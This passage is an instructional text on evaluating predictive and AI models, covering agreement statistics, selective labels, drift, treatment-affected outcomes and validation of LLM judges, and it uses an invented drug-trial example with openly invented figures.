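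Some analysts divide net benefit by the frequency of the event, so that the maximum is always 1 and results from different populations are easier to compare. Decision scientists object that a model is more useful where the event is more common. The reviewers, citing a recent debate, exempt utility measures such as net benefit from their advice to report confidence intervals. The FDA wants intervals for all performance estimates, so a company submitting evidence to the agency would be wise to include them.

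Evaluators should also check results separately for different groups of patients. According to *Fairness gaps persist in clinical AI metrics*, a trade-press summary of a 2026 paper, such checks mostly use measures that depend on a single threshold and give little attention to clinical utility. The Drug A cohort has only 50 reactions, so splitting them by age and sex would make the interval for each group very wide.

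### Quantities

The vial camera in the FDA's Drug B scenario assesses how full each vial is. Suppose that it gives this as a volume in millilitres, and that the manufacturer also measures the volume of each test vial independently and subtracts that measurement from the camera's reading. In this invented test, the differences have a mean of 0.05 mL and a standard deviation of 0.10 mL. The *Bland-Altman limits of agreement* are the range in which about 95% of the differences should fall, if they are roughly normally distributed:

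0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.10 = −0.146 to 0.246 mL

The camera reads slightly high on average. For a single vial, it may read anywhere from about 0.15 mL too low to 0.25 mL too high. The manufacturer should use the product's specification to set the largest tolerable error before the test. If that error is 0.20 mL, the camera fails. Subtracting 0.05 mL from every reading would shift the limits to ±0.196 mL, just inside the tolerance, but the manufacturer would have to confirm this on new vials. In a test of 100 vials, each limit is uncertain by about 0.034 mL either way.

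Plotting each difference against the volume also helps, because a single pair of limits can hide that a camera is accurate for full vials but inaccurate for underfilled ones, which it is meant to detect.

A correlation coefficient can't replace these limits. Correlation is high when the points lie close to any rising straight line, while agreement requires them to lie close to the line where both readings are equal. A camera that read exactly 0.5 mL too high on every vial would have a perfect correlation of 1 even though every reading was wrong.

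*Lin's concordance correlation coefficient* penalises this kind of error. For two sets of readings with means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and correlation ρ, it is

ρ_c = 2ρσ₁σ₂ / [σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²]

If both sets of readings have a standard deviation of 0.20 mL, the differences above imply a correlation of 0.875 and a concordance of 0.85. If the camera's average error grew from 0.05 to 0.5 mL, the correlation would stay at 0.875 but the concordance would fall to 0.21.

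The concordance also depends on how much the vials vary. On a better-controlled filling line, where both standard deviations were 0.10 mL, the same errors in millilitres would give a concordance of only 0.44. For a product with a fixed specification, limits in millilitres are easier to justify.

### Independent test data and drift

Any of these measures can overstate a model's performance if the test data are not independent of the development data. In the FDA's draft, development data include both the training data, which developers use to build the model, and the tuning data, which they use to compare candidate versions. Overlap can be hard to spot. For example, a volunteer who took part in two Drug A trials may appear in both the development data and the test data.

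Developers may also try twenty versions of the model on the test cohort and submit the best one. If all twenty had a true sensitivity of 90% and made their errors independently, the best would catch at least 48 of the 50 reactions about nine times in ten. The company would then report a sensitivity of 96% or more for a model whose true sensitivity is 90%. To prevent this, the company should finalise the model and its cut-off before anyone uses the test data.

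When the company sets aside a random fifth of one trial for testing, the participants are new but the conditions are the same. Van Calster and colleagues call this internal validation. External validation uses data from another place, period or setting. The ADNEX model, developed on data from women recruited between 1999 and 2012, underestimated the risk in women recruited between 2015 and 2019, although it still ranked them well. For manufacturing, the FDA suggests test data from different batches or products.

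The FDA uses the term *data drift* for a mismatch between the development data and the data a model meets in use. In the Drug A trial, older participants, a higher dose or a new laboratory method could each cause it. Such differences also make it unsafe to rank two models by results from different datasets. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is an updated tool for assessing the risk of bias in prediction models and whether they apply to the setting in question.

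### Outcomes that treatment changes

Everyone in the Drug A cohort was in hospital, so the records show who reacts under hospital care, while the company wants to know who would react at home. If nurses noticed early signs in some participants and treated them in time, the records count those participants as non-cases, and the model learns to predict low risk for people like them. Testing on independent data won't expose this mistake, because the test outcomes were also recorded under hospital care.

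*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The model predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Sending them home because of that prediction would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

Adding treatment to the model's inputs doesn't solve the problem. PREDICT, a New Zealand model, gives one 75-year-old smoker who takes blood pressure medication a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If we change the medication entry to "no", the prediction drops to 11%. This doesn't mean that stopping the medication would lower her risk, because people who take it tend to have other conditions that raise their risk, and the model doesn't include all of those.

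Van Geloven and colleagues recommend *prediction under interventions*, which estimates the risk a person would have under each option. For Drug A, that means estimating each person's risk in hospital and at home. The company can't estimate the risk at home from the earlier trials, because no participants went home. It can at least look for participants who received early treatment and count them as cases.

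Evaluating such predictions is also difficult. One method drops patients from the test data once their treatment departs from the option being evaluated, and gives more weight to similar patients who remain. This works only if every type of patient had some chance of staying on that option, and if the recorded characteristics explain who stayed. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that its data supported neither assumption.

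Once the new trial begins, treatment can also make a good model look bad. If physicians gave preventive medicine to flagged participants and averted 20 of the 45 life-threatening reactions the model correctly predicted, the trial would record only 30 reactions, 25 of them in flagged participants. The model's sensitivity would appear to fall to 83% and its positive predictive value to 10.6%.

Conversely, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a harmful model can score well. In its hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter expected survival but respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit. Those patients die sooner than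 they would have with treatment, which widens the survival gap between the two groups, and so the model discriminates well after deployment.

Under simplified assumptions, an evaluator who knows how doctors treated patients before deployment can tell from the change in AUROC whether the model did harm. Everyone in the earlier Drug A trials stayed in hospital. If the only change is that low-risk participants now go home, a falling AUROC is a bad sign because it means more of them are reacting. But if flagged participants also receive preventive medicine, the AUROC may fall because the medicine works. A company that monitors only the AUROC can't tell which has happened.

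Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, under similar assumptions, that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changes no treatments or changes them only where treatment makes no difference to the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This conclusion seems too strong for Drug A, because the model is meant to spare low-risk participants a night in hospital, and the company hopes that going home makes no difference to their outcomes.

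### Outcomes that decisions hide

Jailing a defendant hides the outcome altogether, which creates the selective labels problem mentioned earlier. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, explains that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. Collecting more such cases doesn't make the sample representative.

Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of these, or 15%, fail to return to court. (All figures in this example are invented.) The simplest way to estimate how many of the 400 jailed defendants would have failed to return is to assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Statisticians call such outcomes *missing at random*. The estimate also requires *overlap*, meaning that judges released at least some defendants of every type. The first assumption is doubtful in court, because judges see things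 that the data don't include, such as how a defendant behaves at the hearing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact results only under both assumptions, and gives ranges for cases where the judge knew more than the data include.

With no assumptions, the overall failure rate in the example could be from 9%, if every jailed defendant would have returned, to 49%, if none would have. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) narrows this range by requiring the evaluator to state how far the hidden outcomes might differ from the observed ones. If the jailed defendants' failure rate would have been zero to ten percentage points higher than the released defendants' rate, the overall rate is between 15% and 19%.

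The same approach gives ranges for a model's sensitivity and false positive rate. It can also show how fragile a conclusion is. In loan data from an Australian bank, a credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. Rambachan and colleagues calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be for this gap to disappear, so readers can judge whether differences that large are plausible.

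Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between judges. Their method, *contraction*, starts with the most lenient judge, who might release 90 of 100 defendants, leaving only 10 outcomes unknown. The model selects the 20 riskiest of those 90 for jail. The evaluator compares failures among the remaining 70 with failures among the defendants released by a stricter judge, who released 70 of 100. The comparison is fair only if the court assigns cases to judges at random, and the method can't assess any policy more lenient than the most lenient judge's.

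*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) treats the assignment of judges as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects who goes free but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80% of defendants and a strict judge releases 60%. Of all the defendants each judge sees, 14% of the lenient judge's and 8% of the strict judge's are released and fail to return. The extra 20 percentage points of releases therefore led to 6 extra points of failures. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the defendants they disagree about have a failure rate of 6/20, or 30%.

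To apply that 30% to all defendants with similar records, the evaluator must assume that the hidden factors behind the judges' disagreement are unrelated to risk. In this example, that would mean 80% of the defendants jailed by the lenient judge would not have returned, which is hard to believe. Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions behind exact estimates too strong, and provide ranges for when those assumptions fail.

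Another remedy is to fill in the missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes doing this for cases on which experts decide consistently. If nearly every judge would jail a defendant, the evaluator records a bad outcome. But this assumes that the judges are right, and it uses human judgement in place of an observed outcome. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) compares several ways of filling in outcomes for human rights cases that a court's Grand Chamber never heard, such as copying the results of similar cases or counting the votes of lower-level judges. Each method relies on assumptions that nobody can verify.

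The earlier Drug A trials avoid this problem because everyone stayed under observation, but it could easily arise in the new trial. A participant at home might sleep through a mild reaction or fail to report it, and the company would then count a missed case as a correct clearance. Giving everyone the same follow-up, such as a blood test the next morning, would reduce this risk.

The company could also keep a random tenth of the cleared participants in hospital and compare them with those sent home, to see whether hospital care changes the outcome. This requires no assumptions about hidden risks, but it is expensive when reactions are rare. At the miss rate in the invented cohort, the 76 or so participants kept in hospital would have a total of 0.5 reactions on average, so the company would need a far larger trial for a useful comparison.

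## Measuring agreement between the model and human judges

Evaluators often compare a model with human judges because they have no observed outcome to compare it with. For some tasks, no such outcome could exist. Whether a chatbot's reply is helpful depends on what people think of it, and *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) notes that human judgement defines the correct answer in such cases. For other tasks, the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it is hidden, expensive to obtain or available only later, so evaluators use an expert's judgement instead. For example, a radiologist may judge that a scan shows cancer, but a tissue sample could prove that judgement wrong.

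If a model and a careful panel disagree about helpfulness, either the model is wrong or the evaluator has picked the wrong panel. If they disagree about a scan, the model may well be right, and the evaluator should try to get the outcome for at least a sample of these cases. A pathologist's score for a liver biopsy, the kind of score AIM-NASH produces, is a mixed case because it both describes the slide and stands in for how ill the patient will become.

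The rest of this section covers judges who don't see the model's output before making their own judgements. Agreement after a person has seen the output is a different quantity and belongs with the study of overrides.

### Two tables with the same agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of cases to which two judges give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it can mislead badly when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a model and a person each label 100 chatbot replies as acceptable or harmful. Here are two invented results:

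| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say acceptable | 45 | 85 |
| Only the model says acceptable | 5 | 5 |
| Only the person says acceptable | 5 | 5 |
| Both say harmful | 45 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on "acceptable" | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Agreement on "harmful" | 0.90 | 0.50 |

*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that the judges would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of each answer but ignored the cases:

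κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the balanced set, each judge calls half of the replies acceptable, so chance agreement *p*ₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. In the lopsided set, each judge calls 90% acceptable, which raises chance agreement to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. That leaves only 0.18 between chance and perfect agreement, and kappa is 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

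Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. The judges disagree on 10% of replies in both sets. That is a fifth of the disagreement expected by chance in the balanced set, but more than half of that expected in the lopsided set.

*Agreement on positives* and *agreement on negatives* look at one answer at a time. If both judges give an answer *a* times, and only one of them gives it another *b* + *c* times, agreement on that answer is

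2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

For "harmful" in the lopsided set, this is 10/(10 + 5 + 5) = 0.50, so when one judge calls a reply harmful, the other does so only half the time. The formula is the same as for the F1 score in the previous section, with a second judge in place of the outcome. It ignores agreement on the other class, but that isn't a problem here because we can calculate it for both classes.

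High agreement with a low kappa is common when most items get the same answer. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether legal analyses contained each expected step of reasoning. They agreed 97% of the time, but their kappa was 0.14. If one judge gives the same answer every time, kappa is 0 however often the other judge agrees. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports this happening in some of its annotation tasks.

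### The dispute over chance

Many statisticians regard such low values as a defect of kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* raises one objection, that kappa is calculated as if judges were always guessing, which real judges don't do. Two experts may call most replies acceptable because most are, but kappa treats the agreement this produces as chance.

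The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed *AC1* as an alternative. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For two possible answers, where π is the average share of cases to which the judges give one of them,

*p*ₑ = 2π(1 − π)

In the lopsided set, the chance term is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18)/0.82 = 0.88. The chance term can't exceed 0.5, so AC1 tends to stay close to percent agreement. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* compared many coefficients and concluded that only AC1 and the G index truly measure agreement. For yes/no answers, the G index is 2*p*ₒ − 1, or 0.80 for both tables. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, argues that clinicians need to trust their diagnoses, and that a low kappa alongside high agreement undermines that trust for no good reason.

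The case for kappa is that it measures something other than simple agreement. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that it is close to a measure of *reliability*, the ability to tell patients in a given population apart. If nearly all the patients are alike, judges can agree almost always and still be poor at finding the few who differ. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites Vach and Gerke's objection that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and doesn't repair the same estimate.

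A simple calculation supports this objection. Suppose two judges never read the replies, and each calls a random 90% of them acceptable. They will agree on about 82% of the replies. Their kappa is 0, as it should be, but their AC1 is (0.82 − 0.18)/0.82 = 0.78, which is hard to accept as a measure of agreement beyond chance.

The choice of agreement statistic can change how a study describes its result. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, two raters gave the same answer on 91.2% of 1,170 decisions, with a kappa of 0.63 and an AC1 of 0.885. On Landis and Koch's well-known scale, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect", so reporting AC1 instead of kappa would raise the description from "substantial" to "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that their bands were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity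 score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1.

Kappa and AC1 can move in opposite directions. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) used four language models to look for debt covenants in company filings, then changed the rule for which documents counted. Kappa rose and AC1 fell for all six pairs of models because the change brought the two answers closer to an even split.

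So neither coefficient is safe to compare across datasets with different mixes of cases. When the rare answer is the dangerous one, the AC1 of 0.88 is more misleading, because the judges in the unbalanced set can't agree on which replies are harmful. But an evaluator doesn't have to choose between the coefficients, since the four counts fit in one small table and readers can use them to calculate any of these statistics.

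### Grades, scores and more than two judges

Many judgements are grades on an ordered scale, where a near miss is less serious than a large one. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. On a scale with *K* grades, the credit for a pair of grades *i* and *j* is

linear: *w* = 1 − |*i* − *j*| / (*K* − 1)

quadratic: *w* = 1 − [(*i* − *j*) / (*K* − 1)]²

The evaluator adds up the credit for the observed pairs of ratings and for the pairs expected by chance, then puts the two totals into the kappa formula. On a five-point scale, ratings one grade apart get a credit of 0.75 with linear weights and 0.94 with quadratic weights. Ratings two grades apart get 0.50 with linear weights and 0.75 with quadratic weights.

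Quadratic weights often give a higher kappa, but not always. In *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, two experts gave identical scores to 91% of 324 chatbot answers and were never more than one point apart. Kappa was 0.804 without weights and 0.827 with quadratic weights. For one count in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, linear weights gave 0.91 and quadratic weights only 0.85. This can happen when a few disagreements are large. Because the choice of weights changes the result, the evaluator should fix them before seeing the data. Quadratic weights are also a poor choice if a patient's treatment changes between two neighbouring grades, because they give almost full credit for a one-grade disagreement.

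*Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of judges, for categories or ordered grades, and for data where some judges skipped some cases:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha estimates chance agreement by pooling everyone's ratings and pairing them at random, with a small correction for sample size. In the lopsided set, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa, and it is just as sensitive to a rare class.

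The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is for numerical scores. In its simplest form for several judges who all score the same cases, it is

ICC = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance between judges + leftover error)

With a reasonable number of cases, quadratic weighted kappa and the ICC are nearly equal; in the pharmacology study they were 0.827 and 0.828. Researchers can report the ICC for a single judge or for the average of several, as *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses* does, and the ICC for the average is higher. If a single judge has a reliability of 0.60, the mean of three such judges has a reliability of 3 × 0.60/(1 + 2 × 0.60) = 0.82. A company whose patients will each see one physician should report the ICC for a single physician.

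An average over many judges can also hide one unusual judge. Vanbelle and colleagues use a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians label 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Pairs of obstetricians agree on 73% of recordings on average, with a kappa of 0.45. One obstetrician labels recordings abnormal nearly twice as often as the others do. Without that person, average agreement rises to 88% and kappa to 0.75.

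Twenty recordings are also far too few to measure agreement precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.45 runs from 0.22 to 0.67. To estimate agreement of about 80% to within five percentage points, six obstetricians would each have to read 111 recordings.

### The physician and the model in the Drug A trial

The company running the invented Drug A trial asks a physician to judge the same 1,000 earlier participants it used to test the model. The physician sees neither the model's ratings nor what happened to the participants.

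| | Physician: high risk | Physician: low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: high risk | 110 | 125 | 235 |
| Model: low risk | 120 | 645 | 765 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The model and the human judges agree on 755 of 1,000 participants (75.5%). Chance agreement is 0.235 × 0.230 + 0.765 × 0.770 = 0.643, so kappa is 0.112/0.357, or about 0.31. Agreement is 0.84 on low risk and 0.47 on high risk. The model and the judges flag almost the same number of people, but mostly different people.

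We can't tell from this table whether the model or the physician is more accurate. In the previous section, 50 participants had the reaction and the model flagged 45 of them. All 45 could be among the 110 whom the physician also flagged, and the 5 whom the model missed could be among the 120 whom only the physician flagged. The physician would then have caught every reaction, a sensitivity of 100%, with slightly fewer false alarms than the model. But the 45 could also be among the 125 whom only the model flagged, and the other 5 among the 645 whom both cleared. The physician would then have missed every reaction, a sensitivity of zero. Both cases give the same table and the same kappa of 0.31.

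Kappa can be low even when neither judge is poor. Two judges who each had the model's sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 80%, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would agree on 69% of these participants but have a kappa of only 0.13. This is because the reaction is so rare that most flags are false alarms, and unrelated false alarms usually fall on different people.

Agreement between the physician and the model doesn't guarantee that they are right either. Both flagged the same 110 participants, but at most 50 of those could have had the reaction, so both were wrong about at least 60. A more sophisticated statistical model wouldn't solve this problem. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* points out that if all judges make the same mistake about a case, their answers look the same as if the truth were different and nobody had made a mistake. In that study, a common method for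 estimating the truth from several judges' answers gave unanimous "no" answers a less than 0.01% chance of being wrong, using only the answers themselves.

For Drug A, the company can check the recorded outcomes. Without those outcomes, it could settle the 245 disagreements only by asking more physicians.

### How to build a reference panel

When cases have no known correct answer, evaluators usually combine several people's judgements into one reference answer. They can take the majority answer for categories and the median for grades, since one extreme judge can't shift the median far. They can also have two people judge every case and bring in a third as a tiebreaker only when the two differ. Or the judges can discuss their disagreements until they agree, as two annotators did for *Move Fast and Mend Things*.

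If three experts are each right on 90% of yes/no cases and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. A tiebreaker panel, in which the third expert reads only the cases where the first two disagree, is just as accurate but needs an average of 2.18 readings per case instead of 3. Neither method helps much if the experts tend to make the same mistakes, and the tiebreaker never sees a case that the first two both got wrong.

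Discussion can correct a mistake that a vote would leave in place, since one judge may have noticed a detail the others missed. But it can also give the most senior or confident judge extra weight, and afterwards there is only one opinion to analyse. So it makes sense to record and publish agreement before discussion, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* does.

### The limit set by disagreement among experts

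Experts who disagree with each other can't all agree with the model. The same invented experts, each right 90% of the time, show what this does to the scores:

| Judge | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | One colleague | 82% |
| One expert | Majority of three colleagues | 87.8% |
| One expert | Majority of three that includes this expert | 91% |
| A perfect model | One expert | 90% |
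| A perfect model | Majority of three experts | 97.2% |

If an expert is right about 90% of cases, a model that is right about every case will agree with that expert only 90% of the time. To score higher, it would have to reproduce some of the expert's mistakes. So we can't tell whether a score of 88% against a panel is good until we know what a competent person would score against the same panel.

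We should also compare the model's agreement with the expert majority to how often one expert agrees with the majority of a panel that excludes that expert. Agreement between pairs of experts is too low a benchmark, because a majority makes fewer mistakes than a single expert. Pairs of these experts agree on 82% of cases, while another expert would match the majority on 87.8%. A model that matched the majority on 85% would therefore exceed the pairwise figure but still agree with the majority less often than an expert would. Including experts' own votes in the majority they are scored against would give them an unfair advantage over the model.

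Published comparisons don't always measure models and people against the same reference. In *SciIntBench* (2026), three people labelled 1,000 model responses for compliance with norms of research integrity. Pairs of them agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of responses. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority of the three on 90.8%, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. These similar percentages don't show that the models matched human performance, because a fourth person of similar skill would probably have agreed with the majority somewhat more often than with any one of the three.

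*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) mostly compares its model judge's agreement with the combined label of five experts to the experts' agreement with each other. On one question, the judge had a kappa of 0.77 with the combined label, while the experts' kappas with each other ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. The study also compared the judge with each expert separately. Those kappas, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 across its questions, are better evidence that the judge agrees with an expert about as well as another expert does.

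For numerical scores, no model can be expected to have a correlation above √*R* with the panel's average score, where *R* is the reliability of that average, unless the model shares the panel's errors. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) applied this limit to SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries that people had scored for qualities such as coherence. The average of three experts' coherence scores had a reliability of 0.79, which puts the limit at 0.89. Averaged over four qualities, the best model judge had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts. One expert had a correlation of 0.76 with the other two, so the model's real shortfall, measured against a single expert, is 0.21.

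Five crowdworkers also scored the same summaries, and the model's correlation with their scores was 0.04. Each crowdworker agreed fairly well with the other four (0.62), so they weren't answering at random. Their scores depended partly on which news article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system wrote it, while the experts' scores did reflect the system. The experts' average predicted the crowd's scores no better than the model did.

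Narayanan tested six models of increasing size, and their correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55 while their correlation with the crowd hardly changed. Both panels were reliable by the usual standards, so a high √*R* doesn't mean that a panel is measuring the right thing. The evaluator has to justify the choice of judges separately.

### Panels that are not independent of the model

The SummEval experts scored the summaries twice, and the second time they could see each other's first scores. Their Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that rise may be real improvement, because a colleague's score can draw attention to an overlooked mistake, but some of it is probably just the experts moving towards each other's scores. This convergence may also have raised the benchmark of 0.76 for one expert, which could make it too strict for a model that never saw anyone's scores.

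If the panel saw the model's output, measured agreement is biased in the model's favour. The pathology experts described earlier moved about halfway from their own estimate towards the model's. If members of a reference panel did the same, every difference between panel and model would shrink by about half, and every squared difference by about three quarters, without any change in the model. A company that wants a reference standard has to hide the output from the panel and should report how it did so. The final label is also not independent of the model if the company calls in a tiebreaker only where the model and a first reader disagree, and the tiebreaker knows which answer came from the model.

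A less obvious problem arises when people who labelled the training data also sit on the test panel, because a model learns the habits of the people who labelled its data. Suppose a developer trained a model only on labels from the unusual obstetrician in the example above, and the model learned to copy that person's judgements perfectly. It would score 100% against this obstetrician on new recordings, and between 45% and 60% against each of the other four. The test would seem independent because the recordings were new, but the judge would be the person who labelled the training data. Evaluators should use panel members who had no part in labelling the development data. If there are too few experts for that, they should at least report results against the new members separately.

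### Language models as judges

Many companies now use one language model to grade the output of another because it is much cheaper than asking people. Researchers then have to show that the model judge is a good enough replacement for a human panel. A correlation or an F1 score can't show this without a human benchmark to compare it with.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the fair benchmark into a statistical test, which works as follows:

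1. At least three people and the model label the same items. Usually 50 to 100 items are enough.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside and, for each item, checks how closely the model and that person each match the remaining people.
3. The evaluator counts the share of items on which the model matched at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person matched at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
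4. The model beats that person if its share is significantly greater than the person's share minus a margin ε.
5. After repeating this for each person, with a correction for running several tests, the evaluator passes the model if it beats at least half of them.

For example, suppose three people label a reply as toxic, toxic and not toxic, and the model labels it toxic. If we set aside the third person and compare both that person and the model with the other two, the model matches both and the third person matches neither. If we set aside the first person instead, the model and that person each match one of the other two, so they tie.

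The margin ε is a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest shortfall the evaluator will accept, fixed in advance. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because replacing experts saves more money. If an expert did at least as well as the model on 85% of items, and the model did at least as well as the expert on 70%, the expert could still lose, because the gap of 0.15 is smaller than the margin. Passing the test therefore means that the model is good enough to justify its use, given the savings. Saving money on annotation would be a poor reason to use the same margin where mistakes can injure patients.

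They tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some version of the prompt. Raw agreement with the majority label did not reliably predict which models passed. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority on only 39% of items in a word-association task, but it passed because the crowdworkers agreed so little with each other. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of items in a task of choosing the better of two conversations, but didn't beat any of the three experts. Results also varied within the skin-lesion task, where all the models that could read images passed on questions about colour but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders.

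The paper also proves that an ideal judge would always give the human panel's majority answer for categories and the panel's mean for numerical scores. This is a sensible ideal for judging helpfulness, but for a cancer scan it means that the ideal judge repeats the panel's mistakes.

The test requires the same people to label every item, which rules out much crowdsourced data. Omar and colleagues removed this requirement in November 2026. Their version repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than a tenth of the human disagreement. For example, if the human alpha is 0.60, the disagreement is 0.40, so the model passes if the mixed panel's alpha is at least 0.56. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset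 (35%) passed, and the number rose to 95 when each model used its best prompt.

One of these datasets contains small photographs of known objects, so the test's results can be checked against the correct labels. People label these photographs correctly 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works where human judges are mostly right, but it doesn't show what happens where people and models make the same mistakes. Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limit for every test that relies on human labels.

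The test also becomes unreliable when people hardly agree, because the permitted loss grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2.

A model judge that passes a test of agreement or has a good overall score may still make errors that matter. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge and human raters both graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers, which by the formula above is a kappa of 0.74. But nearly all the disagreements went one way. The judge rejected and people accepted 10.8% of the answers, while the reverse happened for only 0.9%. GPT-4o would therefore have scored 72.0% with the human raters and 62.1% with the model judge. The same number of random disagreements would have mostly cancelled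 out.

A model judge may also agree well with people on only one kind of item. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) asked models whether two database entries described the same thing. The correlation between their scores and human scores was 0.86 to 0.92 overall, but only 0.23 to 0.41 for matching pairs when the prompt revealed the label. (Correlations do tend to fall within a group whose scores are all similar.) In a validation of medical concepts cited by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with people on the original concepts but only 0.24 on altered ones. A company that validates a judge on typical output therefore has little idea how well the judge will do on unusual output, where the company may need it most.

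### Items with more than one defensible answer

All these methods assume each judge has one answer in mind. But a person asked whether a sarcastic reply is toxic may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable, and pick one only because the form requires it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forcing people to pick one answer can lead evaluators to choose the wrong model as a judge.

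For each of 100 borderline replies, a person and a model might both rate "yes" and "no" as reasonable answers to whether the reply is toxic. If the person answers "no" when in doubt and the model outputs "yes", they will disagree on all 100 even though their ratings are the same. A second model that rates all 100 as clearly harmless would agree with the person perfectly. An evaluator choosing by agreement would pick the second model, then be surprised when it let through replies that many people consider toxic.

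The remedy is to ask raters for a *response set*, meaning every answer they consider reasonable, and to compare how often people and the model include each answer. Guerdan and colleagues tested how well judges matched people's decisions about which outputs to block, or estimated the share of outputs with some property. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual methods chose judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In one case, the judge that looked best by a standard measure misjudged the share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points more than the best available judge did.

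These results depend on an assumption about how often a person who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues varied this rate across the range they had measured in models. The usual methods did increasingly badly as the rate rose to 20% or 30%. Nobody knows the true rate for most tasks, but in their experiments, collecting both a forced choice and a response set for 100 items was enough to correct most of the problem.

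An easier option is to add a clearly defined "maybe" to the form before anyone starts rating. The evaluator then also learns which items have no single right answer, and can report the model's agreement with people separately for the rest.

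## Measuring the performance of human and model together

The company running the Drug A trial has compared the model with outcomes and with a physician's judgement, but it still doesn't know what happens when the physician uses the model. So for each of the same 1,000 participants, it also shows the physician the model's rating after the unaided judgement and asks for a final decision. The invented results are:

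| | Reactions caught (of 50) | Others cleared (of 950) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided physician | 40 | 760 | 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Model alone | 45 | 760 | 90% | 80.0% | 80.5% |
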